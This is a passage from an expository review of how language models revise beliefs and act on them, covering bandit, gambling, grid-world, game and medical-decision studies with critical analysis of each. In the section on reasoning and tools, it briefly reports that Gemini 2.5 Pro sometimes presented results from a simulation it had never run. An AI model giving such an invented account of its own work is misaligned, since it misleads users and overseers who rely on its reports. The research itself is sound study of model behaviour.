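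By contrast, an agent who updates in the usual way re-evaluates her options after seeing the opponent dare. She compares −1 for swerving with −10 for daring, so she swerves, however rare crazy opponents are.

| Alice's way of deciding | If c is 0.05 | If c is 0.5 | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluates with updated beliefs | Swerves | Swerves | −1 | −1 |
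| Updateless, closed-minded | Dares | Dares | 0 | −10 |
| Updateless, open-minded | Dares | Swerves | 0 if c is 0.05, −1 if c is 0.5 | −10 if c is 0.05, −1 if c is 0.5 |

Being closed-minded protects an agent from others who would gain by drawing its attention to something. If c is 0.5, a normal opponent can foresee that daring will make the open-minded Alice think of crazy opponents and give way, so he dares. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

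However, a closed-minded agent may drive straight into a collision that it now has good reason to expect. Under the revised prior of 0.5, always daring is worth −5, five times as bad as giving way. The closed-minded plan may even require an action that the agent has discovered to be impossible, in which case the agent needs another rule for choosing what to do.

Macé and colleagues also consider a compromise, an agent that is open-minded except where this would let others exploit it. In the Chicken example, this agent keeps daring and accepts the expected loss of 5. They show that no agent can both always follow the plan that is best according to its revised prior and be immune to exploitation, and they favour following the plan.

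Their preference is reasonable in this example, where being open-minded lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against a normal opponent and raises it by 9 against a crazy one. But it depends heavily on the revised prior. Treating the two kinds of opponent as equally likely gives each a probability of 0.5, an assumption Macé and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If the probability of a crazy opponent is 0.05, open-minded and closed-minded agents both dare. One popular rule for revising priors preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics add that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities, in which case those ratios should change. An opponent who can influence how likely Alice finds the new possibility can therefore influence what she does, even though she never updates on his move.

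## Language models updating on outcomes and evidence in the prompt

Researchers give a language model evidence in a prompt and infer from its answers what the evidence changed. They can't check the revision directly, as they can for Alice in the game of Chicken, because the model has no explicit list of probabilities like hers.

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, ran a test of this kind on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model and the only language model in their study. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. Every machine paid $0.50 or nothing. Its chance of paying was 25% or 75%, and the model had to discover which. The model visited each casino 24 times, and before each choice it read a list of its payouts so far. Its choices improved about as much as people's do in the same task.

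The researchers then looked for a rule that would reproduce these choices. They used the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a classic account of learning, which corrects a machine's value V after each payout r just as Cass corrected her score for the ferry:

V ← V + α × (r − V)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and a softmax rule turns the values into choices. The version that fitted best used separate learning rates α, which averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones.

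If a machine's estimated value starts at $0.25, the average payout, a win pays $0.25 more than expected and raises the value to 0.25 + 0.87 × 0.25 = 0.47. A loss then lowers it only to 0.47 − 0.10 × 0.47 = 0.42. The table compares this learner with one that uses a single rate of 0.5 and with a Bayesian learner that starts by treating every win rate as equally likely, then counts wins and losses.

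| Payouts so far | Rates of 0.87 and 0.10 | Single rate of 0.5 | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One win | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| One win, then one loss | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| One win, then five losses | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

After a win and five losses on a machine, the learner with the fitted rates still values it more than a machine it has never tried. People show the same bias, but less strongly.

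In another task, the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid. The model again updated more after good surprises than bad ones for the machine it had chosen, but it did the opposite for the machine it had passed over. In both cases, it updated more on results that favoured its own choice, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias.

The asymmetry disappeared when the model had not made the choice. In a third task, half the trials reported what "someone else" had won or lost. One learning rate was enough to describe the effect of those results, but describing the effect of the model's own results still took two, 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones.

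### One number per machine

Schubert and colleagues call this belief updating, but their rule stores only one number per machine. That number could combine a belief about how often the machine wins with how much $0.50 is worth, or it could be a cached value. The rule also omits much of what a model of the situation would include, such as whether the odds are fixed or whether other players' results are informative. The researchers could have obtained the same two rates whether Claude v1.3 revised a model of the casino or had no such model.

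A version of the devaluation test would be more revealing. The prompt could announce that each win will now cost $0.50 and each loss will pay $0.50. Only a learner with beliefs about win rates should immediately switch to the machine that wins less often. However, a language model might form those beliefs only after reading the announcement, from the earlier payouts listed in its prompt.

A habit of repeating choices, rather than asymmetric learning, could also produce all three findings. Suppose an agent learns equally from good and bad surprises but tends to repeat its last choice. It will stay with a machine after a loss more often than its value estimates justify, so the fitted rule will make it look insensitive to losses. It will also stay when the other machine would have won, which looks like ignoring good news about that machine. When someone else plays, the agent has no choice of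 its own to repeat, so the asymmetry should vanish. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process might explain their fitted rates, but add that experiments on people have not so far supported the rival explanations.

Schubert and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small networks on many tasks of this kind. These networks earned more than Claude v1.3 or people and showed the same three patterns. The researchers take this as a sign that asymmetric updating is rational here. But such training pushes a network towards the best possible Bayesian strategy, and a Bayesian who counts outcomes gives wins and losses equal weight. If a network close to that ideal still looks asymmetric, the asymmetry may come from describing its behaviour with two fixed learning rates.

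The effect of ownership extends beyond slot machines. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that language models were reluctant to abandon their first answer to a question, but that this reluctance disappeared when the answer came from another model.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested three newer models, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, on a choice between two planets that might hold gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, people divided their visits about equally. With the least random settings, the models made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet in 90% or more of the games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after 3% of visits that yielded no gold, and GPT-4.1 after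 9%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to slow learning combined with almost deterministic choice. Their fit used the same learning rate for good and bad surprises, so it can't show whether these models share Claude v1.3's asymmetry. It also left out any tendency to repeat choices, which might explain much of the stubbornness. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on at least 95% of visits under the same settings, but the better planet was always listed first, and the models nearly always tried the first-listed planet first anyway.

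A study with real penalties seems to show the opposite. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which two of four card decks offer large rewards but pay less in the long run. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all did better than people, and all except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to penalties than people did.

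This does not contradict the casino results. The penalty measure describes how bad a loss is, which is closer to an outcome preference, while the casino study's rate for bad surprises describes how far an estimate moves after a disappointment. A learner could count each dollar lost as two and still be slow to lower its estimate. The term "learning rate" also has different meanings. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' fit, a high rate means that past outcomes keep their influence, while in the Rescorla-Wagner rule it means that the latest outcome largely replaces them.

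### Checking answers against Bayes' rule

Researchers can test belief revision more directly by obtaining a model's probabilities before and after some evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short texts. In one, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, who could be Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers social observers. For two possibilities A and B and evidence E, Bayes' rule requires that

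log [P(A | E) / P(B | E)] − log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is how far the model's odds moved, and the right side is how far they should have moved, given the probability the same model assigns to a fan of each author making the remark. The test therefore measures internal consistency, and a model could pass it even if it were wrong about both authors.

Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the actual and required changes in log odds rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion weights. Larger models generally did better in all five model families. But a correlation does not measure whether the updates are the right size, and every model moved its odds too little. That Qwen model's log odds changed by about 0.48 times the required amount. If a remark were four times as likely from an Austen fan, even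 odds should become 4 to 1, or 80%, but an update of that size would give about 1.9 to 1, or 66%.

These were all base models, which lack the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and none was larger than the Qwen model. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that this result came from the study's measure, which was based on the size of the errors and so may have penalised more confident predictions.

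Evidence may also lose influence with age. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models a sequence of 100 observations, either rolls of a biased die or numbers scattered around a mean. Halfway through, the die began to favour another face, or the mean changed. They compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that multiplies the weight of all its past evidence by a constant discount factor γ before each new observation.

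If γ were 0.9, for example, an observation from ten steps back would count 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times as much as a new one. The total would never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 observations' worth of evidence, however long the sequence. A learner that forgets nothing has a γ of 1. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and lower in models trained to follow instructions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models forget by nature, but their two tasks can't establish this because forgetting was useful in both. A learner that suspected someone might swap the die would also, rightly, discount old rolls. If the die never changed, such a learner should gradually come to trust its old rolls more, while one that forgot at a fixed rate would not.

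### What reasoning and tools change

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first checked whether models' stated probabilities were coherent enough to count as beliefs. If an agent gives one team a 60% chance of winning and its only rival a 50% chance, it should be willing to pay $0.60 and $0.50 for tickets that each pay $1 if that team wins. It then loses $0.10 whoever wins. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, the answers allowed such sure losses in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and type of error. When they asked the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models' coherence seems to depend on being able to read their earlier answers.

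For the main test, the researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six laboratory experiments. The prompt gave the starting probability of each class and the information needed to calculate how likely each result was. The model chose experiments, read the results and gave updated probabilities. When the models didn't reason in writing, all five soon departed from Bayes' rule. By the end, they assigned the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal experimenter would have.

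Three of the models could also reason before answering. When they did, their updates were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal experimenter. Reasoning also helped in a game of twenty questions, where the researchers judged each model by its own estimates of how well an animal fitted the answers. Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Reasoning alone was not enough when the probabilities had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the difficulty, but either made crude approximations or reported results from a simulation it had never run. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal experimenter. This result comes from a single model.

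Filbry and colleagues measured the models against different standards from those Imran and colleagues used, and much of the models' improvement came from reasoning rather than size. Filbry and colleagues' protein test also doesn't require noticing when the list of possibilities is incomplete, which is part of revising a belief in practice. The prompt supplied the model of the situation, including every class and the odds for every experiment, so the language model only had to work out which class was most likely. Bea did much the same when she inferred from one storm that the season was rough, and she didn't have to look for missing possibilities either.

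### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two observers can make the same prediction but respond differently to the next piece of evidence. If every bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, an observer who has seen k heads in n tosses should predict another head with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2).

| Earlier tosses | Prediction now | After one more head | After 12 heads in 16 more tosses |
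|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 20 heads in 40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief. They call the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in m new tosses, then estimate how strongly the final prediction depends on each. If it depends on the old proportion with slope a and on the new one with slope S, the weight is

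w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes are 64/82 and 16/82, so w is 16 × 64/16 = 64.

The learning rates from the casino can also be compared with those of an ideal observer, who after seeing n outcomes moves its prediction by 1/(n + 3) of the next surprise. Claude v1.3's rate for bad news, 0.10, is the rate the observer would use after seven outcomes, so the model chose as if its estimates rested on about that much evidence. Its rate for good news, 0.87, is higher than the observer would use even for the first outcome, so there it chose as if its estimates rested on almost no evidence.

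Li, Wu and colleagues tested nine open models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a list of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary of the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two as the same evidence. The researchers picked cases in which a model gave almost the same estimate after both, then added 16 tosses. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved about equally far in both cases, and this no longer held when the question changed.

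That question was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses instead of the chance of heads on the next toss. Both answers should rest on the same evidence, but the weights of some larger models changed a great deal.

| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
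| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. Imran and colleagues found that larger models did better, but they measured something different, a correlation that compares updates across many pieces of evidence. A model can score well on it while treating every belief as far too firm or too weak.

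Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the models estimate an answer again from the text each time rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it, so a belief is only as firm as the evidence the model recovers on that reading. A summary includes the total, but a quick answer may be based only on the proportion.

To test this, the researchers installed a belief that did not come from any text. They recorded how a network's internal activity differed between lists with many heads and lists with few, then added this difference to its activity while it read another list. This changed the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as intended, but after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen. An ordinary list of tosses kept more than 40% of its influence. A neutral passage about a town library, the same length as the new tosses, did not remove the change, so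 the evidence in the tosses had removed it. But Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, kept the installed belief at least as well as an ordinary one, so the proposal may not apply to every kind of model.

Three of the models weighed the new evidence more accurately when they reasoned in writing first. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67, whether the tosses came as a list or a summary. Among three commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 both gave weights near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave summaries only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of lists. The researchers could not switch off Claude's reasoning, so its good result may depend on that reasoning.

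A discount factor, which treats a model as forgetting old evidence at a steady rate, may describe the die-rolling task well without being a fixed property of the model. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss by continuing the sequence, the weight it gave a list hardly grew beyond 32 tosses, as expected from steady forgetting. But when the 16 new tosses continued the old list on the same line, they did not change its prediction, although steady forgetting should have given the newest tosses the most influence. The same tosses did change its prediction when they were on a separate line.

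The difference between a belief's content and its weight also matters when an assistant replaces a long record with a summary to save space. Its next answer may stay the same, but when new evidence arrives, it may abandon the belief too easily or hold on to it too long.

### Slow adaptation in repeated play

Dubedy (2026) argues in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* that GPT-4.1 barely revises its beliefs while gambling. The prompt gave the model the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person and let it play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds or stop earlier. It played 37 rounds on average in the poor role and about one in the rich role. The model also gave a risk score each round, and in the poor role this score barely correlated with the round number (0.03).

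This result is weak evidence that the model's beliefs were fixed, because a risk score can reflect the player's small bankroll as well as the odds. The calculation also combined three machines, one of which was fair and gave little reason for the risk score to rise. The model's fairness scores did respond to the odds, averaging 60 out of 100 for the fair machine and 54 for one that won only 35% of the time.

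The response was still small. A typical run of 50 rounds on the worse machine might contain 17 wins, which is about 13 times as likely at a 35% win rate as at 50%. Yet GPT-4.1 judged that machine "likely biased" in only 2% of rounds and was uncertain in 93%. These figures include early rounds, when uncertainty was reasonable, so fairness scores from the last few rounds would be a better test. Different outcome preferences can explain the large difference in playing time without any change of belief, because the prompt told the rich player to preserve wealth and the poor player to take calculated risks before either saw a result.

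In other cases the model reasons soundly but doesn't act on its reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three Gemma 2 models up to 20 buttons with unknown payoffs and 50 presses to find the best one. The models explained their reasoning before each press, and 87% of the explanations were correct. Even when the explanation was correct, the models made the greedy choice 64% of the time, pressing the best-paying button they had already tried.

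As a result, they stopped exploring too soon. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average, and without written reasoning all three tried about 25%. The smallest model instead tended to repeat whatever was frequent in its history. When one button appeared repeatedly, it chose that button 96% of the time, however small the reward, while the largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the smallest model was copying a pattern because of its original training on text.

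A model that explains the correct strategy but acts greedily may have learned to explain strategies and to choose buttons from different examples, without learning to base its choices on its explanations. Its greedy behavior therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it values quick rewards more than its explanations suggest. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for the payoffs they earned, made them explore more and brought their choices closer to their explanations, though they still explored too little.

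The Gemma 2 models had at most 27 billion weights and normally only 256 tokens (word fragments) for their reasoning and answer together. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested had to choose experiments as well as interpret them, and the best of them matched an ideal experimenter, so newer models can act on what they work out in at least some tasks. But the prompts in that study listed the experiments and the odds of each result, while the Gemma 2 models could learn about a button only by pressing it.

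## Language model agents whose beliefs and choices are measured separately

When the Gemma 2 models explained the right strategy and then pressed the wrong button, they may have lacked a belief they needed, wanted quick rewards too much, or failed to act on what they believed and wanted. Their explanations aren't enough to identify the cause, because the models may not have used them when choosing. To tell these failures apart, a researcher needs to estimate the model's beliefs without relying on its choices, then check whether the choices fit those beliefs.

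Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers and whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. The model had to collect a key and reach a goal behind a locked door on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasoned, then moved left, right, up or down. There are 142 possible states, each defined by the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. A given move from a given state always has the same result, so the researchers could calculate the best moves from each state.

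### Estimating beliefs and values

To estimate beliefs, Okcu and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the agent's position, another whether it had the key, and another whether the door was open. The researchers multiplied the probes' probabilities, leaving out impossible combinations, to get a probability for every state. They made one estimate from the activity at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and another from the activity at the last words of the reasoning, just before the move. They tested the probes on states the probes had not been trained on.

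Okcu and colleagues also asked the model questions directly, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. On 15 states where they compared the two methods, the model's answers about walls were always right, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. But the model answers such questions in a separate run, and may compute something then that it did not compute when it chose its move. They therefore analysed the answers separately and used only the probes to measure how well moves fitted beliefs.

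To estimate the model's values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that best explain an agent's choices. The method assumes that the model chose by a softmax rule, so moves leading to more valuable states were more likely. A state's value is a weighted sum of the network's average activity in that state, and the researchers adjusted the weights to make the model's actual moves as probable as possible. A cell may get a high value only because the agent expects to reach the key from it, so these values are not strictly outcome preferences.

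### Splitting the regret

The regret of a move is the value of the best state the agent could have reached minus the value of the state it did reach. An agent that is unsure where it stands has an expected regret, the average over the states it considers possible. Writing q(s) for its probability of being in state s, and V(s, a) for the value of the state that action a leads to from there, the expected regret is

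Δ = Σ q(s) × max V(s, b) − Σ q(s) × V(s, a)

Adding and subtracting the expected value of the best single action, max Σ q(s) × V(s, b), splits this into two parts:

R = max Σ q(s) × V(s, b) − Σ q(s) × V(s, a)

I = Σ q(s) × max V(s, b) − max Σ q(s) × V(s, b)

Okcu and colleagues call R the belief-action gap, which is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief. I is the value of perfect state information, or what the agent would gain on average by learning the true state before choosing. An agent with a vague belief has an R of zero if it takes the best action given that belief, however large its I.

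Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 that the agent is below a gap in a wall, and 0.3 that it is one cell further along, below solid wall. Moving up is worth 10 from the first cell and 0 from the second. Moving right is worth 4 from the first cell and 6 from the second.

| Move | Below the gap | Below solid wall | Expected value if q is 0.7 | Expected value if q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
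| Up | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Right | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Best move once the state is known | 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 8 |

The agent moves right. With the belief at 0.7, the belief-action gap is 7 − 4.6 = 2.4 and the value of information is 8.8 − 7 = 1.8, which add up to an expected regret of 4.2. If the decoded belief had been 0.5, the gap would be 0 and the value of information 3. The agent would then appear perfectly consistent despite making the same move with the same values, because a less certain belief gives less reason to favour either move.

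### What changed while the model reasoned

Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts at the grid. They also made the model choose a move immediately after reading each prompt, to see what reasoning changed. The table gives averages for all decisions and for the 762 whose states were new to the probes. Entropy measures how spread out a belief's probabilities are.

| Quantity | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
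|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the gap was smaller but the decoded beliefs were less precise. In new states, the position probe's top prediction was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and accuracy about the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about its state more precise.

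The numbers fit that conclusion, but as the wall example shows, a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe gave the right answer both times, but the problem remains because the decoded beliefs became vaguer there too. The values before and after reasoning also came from separate models. A fairer comparison would score the immediate move and the reasoned move against the same belief and values.

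The agent also probably did not become less sure of where it was. The whole grid stayed in view and no new evidence arrived, so the change happened during reasoning. By the end, the activity near the last words may have mainly encoded the chosen direction, with the agent's position stored somewhere the probes did not cover.

The estimated values are weaker evidence still. They predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves from new states after reasoning and 29.2% before reasoning, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. If the estimates miss something the agent cares about, a move that fits its actual preferences will count as a belief-action gap. The opposite error is also possible, because the researchers infer the values from the same kind of choices that they then judge. If the agent often makes a particular mistake, the method may treat that mistake as a preference.

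In a separate experiment with four rooms, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when the training labels were the best moves instead of the model's own. Okcu and colleagues take such results to mean that the network's activity contains a better ranking of the moves than its behaviour shows. However, the labels supplied the right answers, so the improvement shows only that someone who knows the best moves can learn to read them from the activity.

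### Changing its mind without correcting a belief

Okcu and colleagues tracked 1,276 decisions as they formed by interrupting the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and making it choose a move at each one. The probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. On average, the preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled before it did so, by a median of 523 tokens.

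For 46 of these decisions, they also asked six questions as the reasoning progressed: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). The preference switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

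The model's beliefs may have changed along with its choices without the six questions detecting it, because they covered only the agent's immediate surroundings, the key and the door. If the model realised that the corridor on its left was a dead end, it would revise what it expected from going left, but all six answers would stay the same. The count also misses changes in confidence that leave the most likely answer the same. Such changes seem to matter, since the answers and their uncertainty helped to predict when a good preference was about to turn into a bad one. The result does make it unlikely that mistakes about nearby walls explain most of the changes of mind.

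Okcu and colleagues found three cases that better fit the idea of a belief-action gap. In these cases, the model walked into a wall after choosing a direction that it correctly described as blocked when asked.

The written reasoning strongly influenced the move. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning that had led to a different move in another, the model gave that different move a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. They also tested adding a sentence saying that the model had checked the grid again and thought its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

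Editing the network's activity had much less effect. A probe could predict how decided the model was from its activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. But when the researchers pushed this activity towards a chosen move, the model made that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a push in a random direction. Replacing the activity over all 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. A probe can therefore decode information from activity that has little effect on the model's choice when edited, so a decoded belief may not be the one the agent acts on.

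### Opponents who reveal themselves round by round

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied games in which the model has to infer hidden information from other players' actions, whereas in the grid it could see everything it needed. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, and asked separately whether the models formed accurate beliefs from their observations and whether they acted well on those beliefs.

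In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round. The prompt gives the payoffs and the history, but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of choosing A. The researchers used a probe to estimate the model's belief about that probability, and also asked the model for it. They did the same for an opponent's card in a poker variant, and for two hidden facts in The Chameleon, a game where all but one player know a secret word.

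The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different and probably weaker kind of probe. To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the information in the prompt. This predictor was nearly as accurate as the probes for the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past choices, but it stayed near chance for the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies at which neither player would gain by switching alone. So in at least some cases, the network had computed information that was missing from its statements.

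The larger models' beliefs about which of two types of opponent they faced were right more than 75% of the time when the types differed only in how often they chose A. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, so that the inference needed several steps. Over a long game, changes in the decoded beliefs also drifted away from those that Bayes' rule requires. Llama's beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later.

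To examine how models act on their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100%, Llama's own play scored 34.4%. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have scored about 97.5%, closing 96.2% of the gap between Llama's score and 100%. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than the models did.

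Best responses to the decoded beliefs improved the payoff in about 95% of games, but this figure includes very small improvements. The researchers compared the best responses with the model's whole distribution over A and B, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 0.99 would still count as falling short. They report the same conclusion when they use only the model's most likely action.

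More seriously, it is unclear how much of the lost payoff has to do with beliefs at all. In Sobotka and colleagues' example game, choosing A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points and choosing B earns it 9.6 or 7.9. B is better whatever the opponent does, yet the history shows the model choosing A in some rounds. If the four payoffs are independent random numbers, one action is better in this way in half of all games. A player that loses points in those games has failed to compare the payoffs, but may have no trouble using its beliefs about opponents. The results would be easier to interpret if the researchers had separately reported the games in which the better action depends on the opponent's choice.

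Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference followed the letter A when the researchers rearranged the labels. This bias resembles a cached value for the letter itself, and is neither a belief about the opponent nor a preference about points.

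Pushing a model's internal activity towards a different decoded belief about the opponent had a limited effect on its choices. They moved in the expected direction in about 70% of the repeated games, but in poker, gpt-oss-20b's choices did so only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more and partly corrected the bias towards A, but it did not reliably earn them more points.

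### Testing choices against stated probabilities

Researchers can't decode the internal activity of most commercial models, so they compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices, classically by offering it bets. Suppose a bet wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the bet is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) is above 0, which means p is above one third. If a model gives the event a 60% probability but turns down the bet, the stated probability doesn't seem to reflect its belief.

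Pal and colleagues tested in 2025 whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from 2026, reports their finding that well-calibrated statements did not necessarily lead to consistent actions. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, the events it calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.) However, a model that refuses a bet may still believe what it says if it gives more weight to losing one point than to winning two.

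In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models' stated beliefs without assuming anything about the models' preferences. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one chat for the probability of a condition, then in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the patient's condition, then among patients given the same probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. If a model gives 100 patients a probability of 30% each, and those it diagnoses turn out to be ill twice as often as the others, its decisions must have used information that the stated probability left out.

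The tests covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases of each. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the decision contained some information that the stated probability did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15.2% for Llama-4 Scout, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.9% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

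The researchers also checked whether the models' choices moved consistently towards actions that suit an ill patient as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama-4 Scout on fever. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs are imperfect summaries of what guides a model's decisions, though close to adequate for the strongest models.

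### One number behind sixteen answers

Wilder, who worked on the medical study, then asked the question more generally. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a belief as a hidden number that no single answer reveals exactly. If a model has such a belief, an observer who infers the number from some of the model's answers should be able to predict the rest.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment gave the higher result. They asked 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve covered four decision thresholds, each worded in three ways.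 For a threshold of one third, for example, the model might be told to screen anyone at or above that probability, told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered the bet described above.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of choosing an action rises with the hidden belief z according to

log [P(act) / P(don't act)] = α + β × log [z / (1 − z)]

where β is positive. They fit α and β for each question on one set of patients or games, then predict answers in new ones. To score the predictions, they take pairs of cases in which the model answered differently and count how often the prediction puts them in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Letting the belief consist of two numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

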